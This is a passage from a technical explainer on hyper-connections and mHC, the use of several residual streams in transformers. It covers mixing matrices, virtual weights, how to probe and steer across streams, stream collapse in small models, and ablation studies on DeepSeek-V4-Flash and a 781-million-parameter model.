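| Updates | Stream one | Stream two | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.11 |

Each update multiplies the difference between the streams by 0.8 and leaves their total unchanged. After ten updates, the difference is about 0.11 of its original size, so the streams give later components little indication of where the signal came from. If the streams exchanged only 1 percent per update, the difference would still be 0.82 of its original size after ten updates.

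To get such a matrix, the model takes the exponential of each raw entry, then rescales the columns and the rows in turn, 20 times. The result is approximate, and in the 27-billion-parameter model the largest amplification over many layers was about 1.6. The read and write weights can't be negative either.

The column rule also preserves part of the single-stream picture. If $s_l$ is the sum of the streams and $c_l$ is the sum of the write weights, then

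$$s_{l+1} = s_l + c_l\, f_l(r_l X_l).$$

In the two-stream example, the sum of the streams goes from (4, 4) to (4, 7). The change, (0, 3), is 1.5 times the component's output. So the sum of the streams is still a plain sum of what the components wrote, up to scale, but the components read a weighted combination of the streams instead of this sum.

*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) objects that the constraint limits what the mixing can express. For instance, no matrix of this kind can subtract one stream from another.

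### Gains, costs and use in DeepSeek-V4

Xie and colleagues trained models with 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters. With mHC, the largest model finished training with a loss 0.021 nats lower than the single-stream baseline and scored higher on all eight reported benchmarks. The table shows four of them.

| Benchmark | One stream | Four streams, free mixing | Four streams, mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
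| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |

Freely mixing the streams already gave most of the gain, so mHC's main contribution is stability. The advantage over a single stream was only slightly smaller in the largest model than in the smallest.

The main drawback is the extra data that must move in and out of memory. For each update, a single-stream model reads the equivalent of two stream vectors and writes one. A straightforward implementation with four streams reads about 21 and writes about 13. With specially written code, Xie and colleagues kept the additional training time to 6.7 percent.

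DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), confirms that both versions of V4 use mHC with four streams. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and streams of 7,168 dimensions, and V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and streams of 4,096. V4-Flash therefore keeps 16,384 numbers per token position, although each component receives only 4,096. DeepSeek also changed the attention layers and the optimizer, so V4's scores don't show how much the extra streams help.

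### Virtual weights acquire a factor

With several streams, an earlier component $i$ writes to each stream in some proportion, the mixing matrices redistribute the result, and a later component $j$ reads each stream in some proportion. The virtual weights, until now just the product of two matrices, become

$$g_{ij}\; W_{\text{in}}^{j}\, W_{\text{out}}^{i}, \qquad g_{ij} = r_j\, M_{j-1}\cdots M_{i+1}\, w_i.$$

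The factor $g_{ij}$ is a single number. Mixing exchanges whole vectors between streams without rearranging their entries, so it can't rotate a written vector. In mHC it can't reverse one either, because the mixing weights are never negative. If one component writes only to stream one and a later component reads only from stream one, ten updates with the matrix above give a factor of 0.55. If the later component reads only from stream two, the factor is 0.45. Without mixing, this second factor would be zero, so the later component would receive nothing from the earlier one even if both used the same direction.

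The strength of the connection between two components no longer depends only on the weights, because $g_{ij}$ can change with the input. V4-Flash has 86 attention and MLP layers, so it has 3,655 of these factors at every token position, one for each pair of layers. Researchers can record the factors on a particular text and hold them fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did with attention patterns, but they then miss how changes in the streams affect the factors.

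### Which vector should a probe read?

A researcher who wants to train a probe or an SAE on a model with several residual streams has several vectors to choose from. One component might write $5d$ to stream one while another writes $-5d$ to stream two, where $d$ is the direction for "this text is French".

| Vector | Reading along d |
|---|---|
| Stream one | 5 |
| Stream two | −5 |
| Sum of the streams | 0 |
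| Input of a component with read weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 3 |

A probe on the sum would miss the feature. A probe on one component's input would show what that component receives, but a component with different read weights receives something else. Joining all the streams into one long vector keeps all the information but gives the probe four times as many dimensions. The logit lens has a similar problem because the unembedding takes only one vector. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* documentation mentions a learned contraction of the streams in the part of V4 that predicts extra tokens. However, a contraction learned for the last layer may not suit the middle of the network.

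The closest equivalent to ordinary steering is to add the same vector to every stream. Mixing then leaves the added vector unchanged, because each row of the mixing matrix sums to one, and every component receives the vector scaled by the sum of its read weights. A vector added to one stream reaches only the components that read that stream or another stream it has been mixed into.

Studying a single stream is less arbitrary than studying a single coordinate within it, because a general rotation of the streams into one another would break the rule against negative weights. We can still renumber the streams without changing the model if we reorder all the weights to match, so "stream 2" in one model has no counterpart in another.

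### One dominant stream in small models

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* that small four-stream models made little use of their extra streams. One stream supplied most of each component's input and received most of its output. Beyond the earliest layers, the mixing matrices were close to the identity. Alimaskina et al. suggest that a small early imbalance between streams reinforces itself, because the vector in a stream that receives more output grows longer and so makes up more of what later components read.

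They trained a crosscoder across the four streams instead of across layers, so they could find features without choosing a stream in advance. They assigned each feature to the stream where its vector was longest, and from layer 4 onwards most features fell in the dominant stream. Reconstructing a stream with longer vectors requires longer feature vectors, so part of this result may only reflect the difference in length unless the streams are first scaled to the same size.

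They also trained models with most of the mixing matrices fixed at the identity. On text like the training data, perplexity improved from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and barely changed in the larger one (24.51 to 24.54), but on a different dataset the larger model got worse, from 50.95 to 55.15. This seems to conflict with an experiment by Xie and colleagues, in which mixing alone gave 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss. The two groups used different variants and model sizes, which may explain the disagreement. Starting the streams at slightly different scales, instead of as identical copies, made their lengths more equal and lowered perplexity in most comparisons.

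### Four streams at full size

V4-Flash behaves differently from the small models. In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the model's read, write and mixing weights on 512 texts. A typical component used about two of the four streams, as measured by the same kind of ratio that Oskin used to count dimensions. The streams it used depended on its depth in the network. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 places measured in the first half of the network, and stream 2 or 3 had the largest at 36 of the 42 in the second half. The streams also held different vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 after the first layer.

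Zhao and colleagues then altered the trained model without retraining it.

| Change | Rise in perplexity | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.2 |
| No mixing in layers 22 to 42 | 1.9% | 84.3 |
| No mixing in layers 0 to 21 | 41.4% | Not reported |
| Average mixing matrices in layers 0 to 21 | 0.2% | 84.0 |
| Each component reads its top three streams | 2.4% | 83.8 |
| Each component writes to its top two streams | 14.0% | 77.6 |

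The result in the fourth row is useful for interpretability. The mixing matrices can depend on the input, but replacing the early ones with fixed averages does almost no harm, so researchers can treat this part of $g_{ij}$ as nearly constant. Zhao and colleagues did not run the same test on the read and write weights, which usually favour the same stream throughout a text but can vary in strength.

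The last row shows why perplexity alone is not enough to judge whether a stream is dispensable. Restricting writes to two streams left the MMLU score unchanged at 85.4 but lowered the GSM8K score from 95.8 to 58.2. Removing early mixing had a large effect, but the later layers had learned to work with mixed streams, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained without mixing would be worse. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview uses four streams with the mixing matrix fixed at the identity.

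These measurements show how V4-Flash routes vectors, not which features the vectors contain. The crosscoder results come from models about a thousand times smaller, so they are weak evidence about where features are stored in a deployed model. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), which trains different streams for different objectives, also says that research on how models use their streams has only begun.

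### Removing streams and putting one back

Two streams can hold similar vectors without being interchangeable. Peng, Rai and colleagues tested this in *Ablate and Rescue* (March 2026) on a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters, which they trained and released. In its middle layers, the streams formed two groups, with similar representations within each group.

They first ran the model on a slightly different sentence, took one stream's vector at one layer, and inserted it into the original run. Inserting vectors from streams 0 and 2 changed the predictions more than inserting vectors from streams 1 and 3. They measured the change in the whole output distribution rather than in correct answers, because the model had learned so few facts that only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts were usable.

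The main experiment set two streams to zero at a given layer, then restored one while keeping the mixing matrices fixed. It used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to quantify how much of the damage this repaired.

| Streams removed | Repaired by restoring the lower-numbered one | Repaired by restoring the higher-numbered one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
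| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, since restoring either one largely makes up for the loss of both. They contrast this with streams 1 and 3, where restoring stream 3 helps much more than restoring stream 1. Results from all three pairs that include stream 1 suggest that it matters least.

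The evidence for redundancy is weaker. Streams 2 and 3 give an even more balanced result than streams 0 and 2, so 0 and 2 are not a special pair. A high repair rate also doesn't require one stream to hold a spare copy of the other's signal. Suppose two streams each supply half of a signal, and the model needs both halves. Removing both changes a logit by 2, and restoring one leaves a change of 1. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so it falls from 4 units to 1, a repair of 75 percent. A better test would remove one stream at a time and see whether the output stays the same. Replacing a stream with its average, instead of zero, would also keep the inputs to the remaining layers closer to normal.

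mHC models seem to have the same kinds of attention heads as models without mHC, though perhaps in different layers. In informal experiments in 2026 on models of the same size, induction heads and previous-token heads appeared in earlier layers with mHC than without it, and duplicate-token heads appeared in later ones. The induction heads kept their usual attention pattern, but the previous-token heads often looked more like attention sinks, so the experimenter had to find them by ablation. The experimenter compared only one trained model of each kind, so some of these differences may come from chance in training. The experiments also did not examine what the heads' OV circuits copy.
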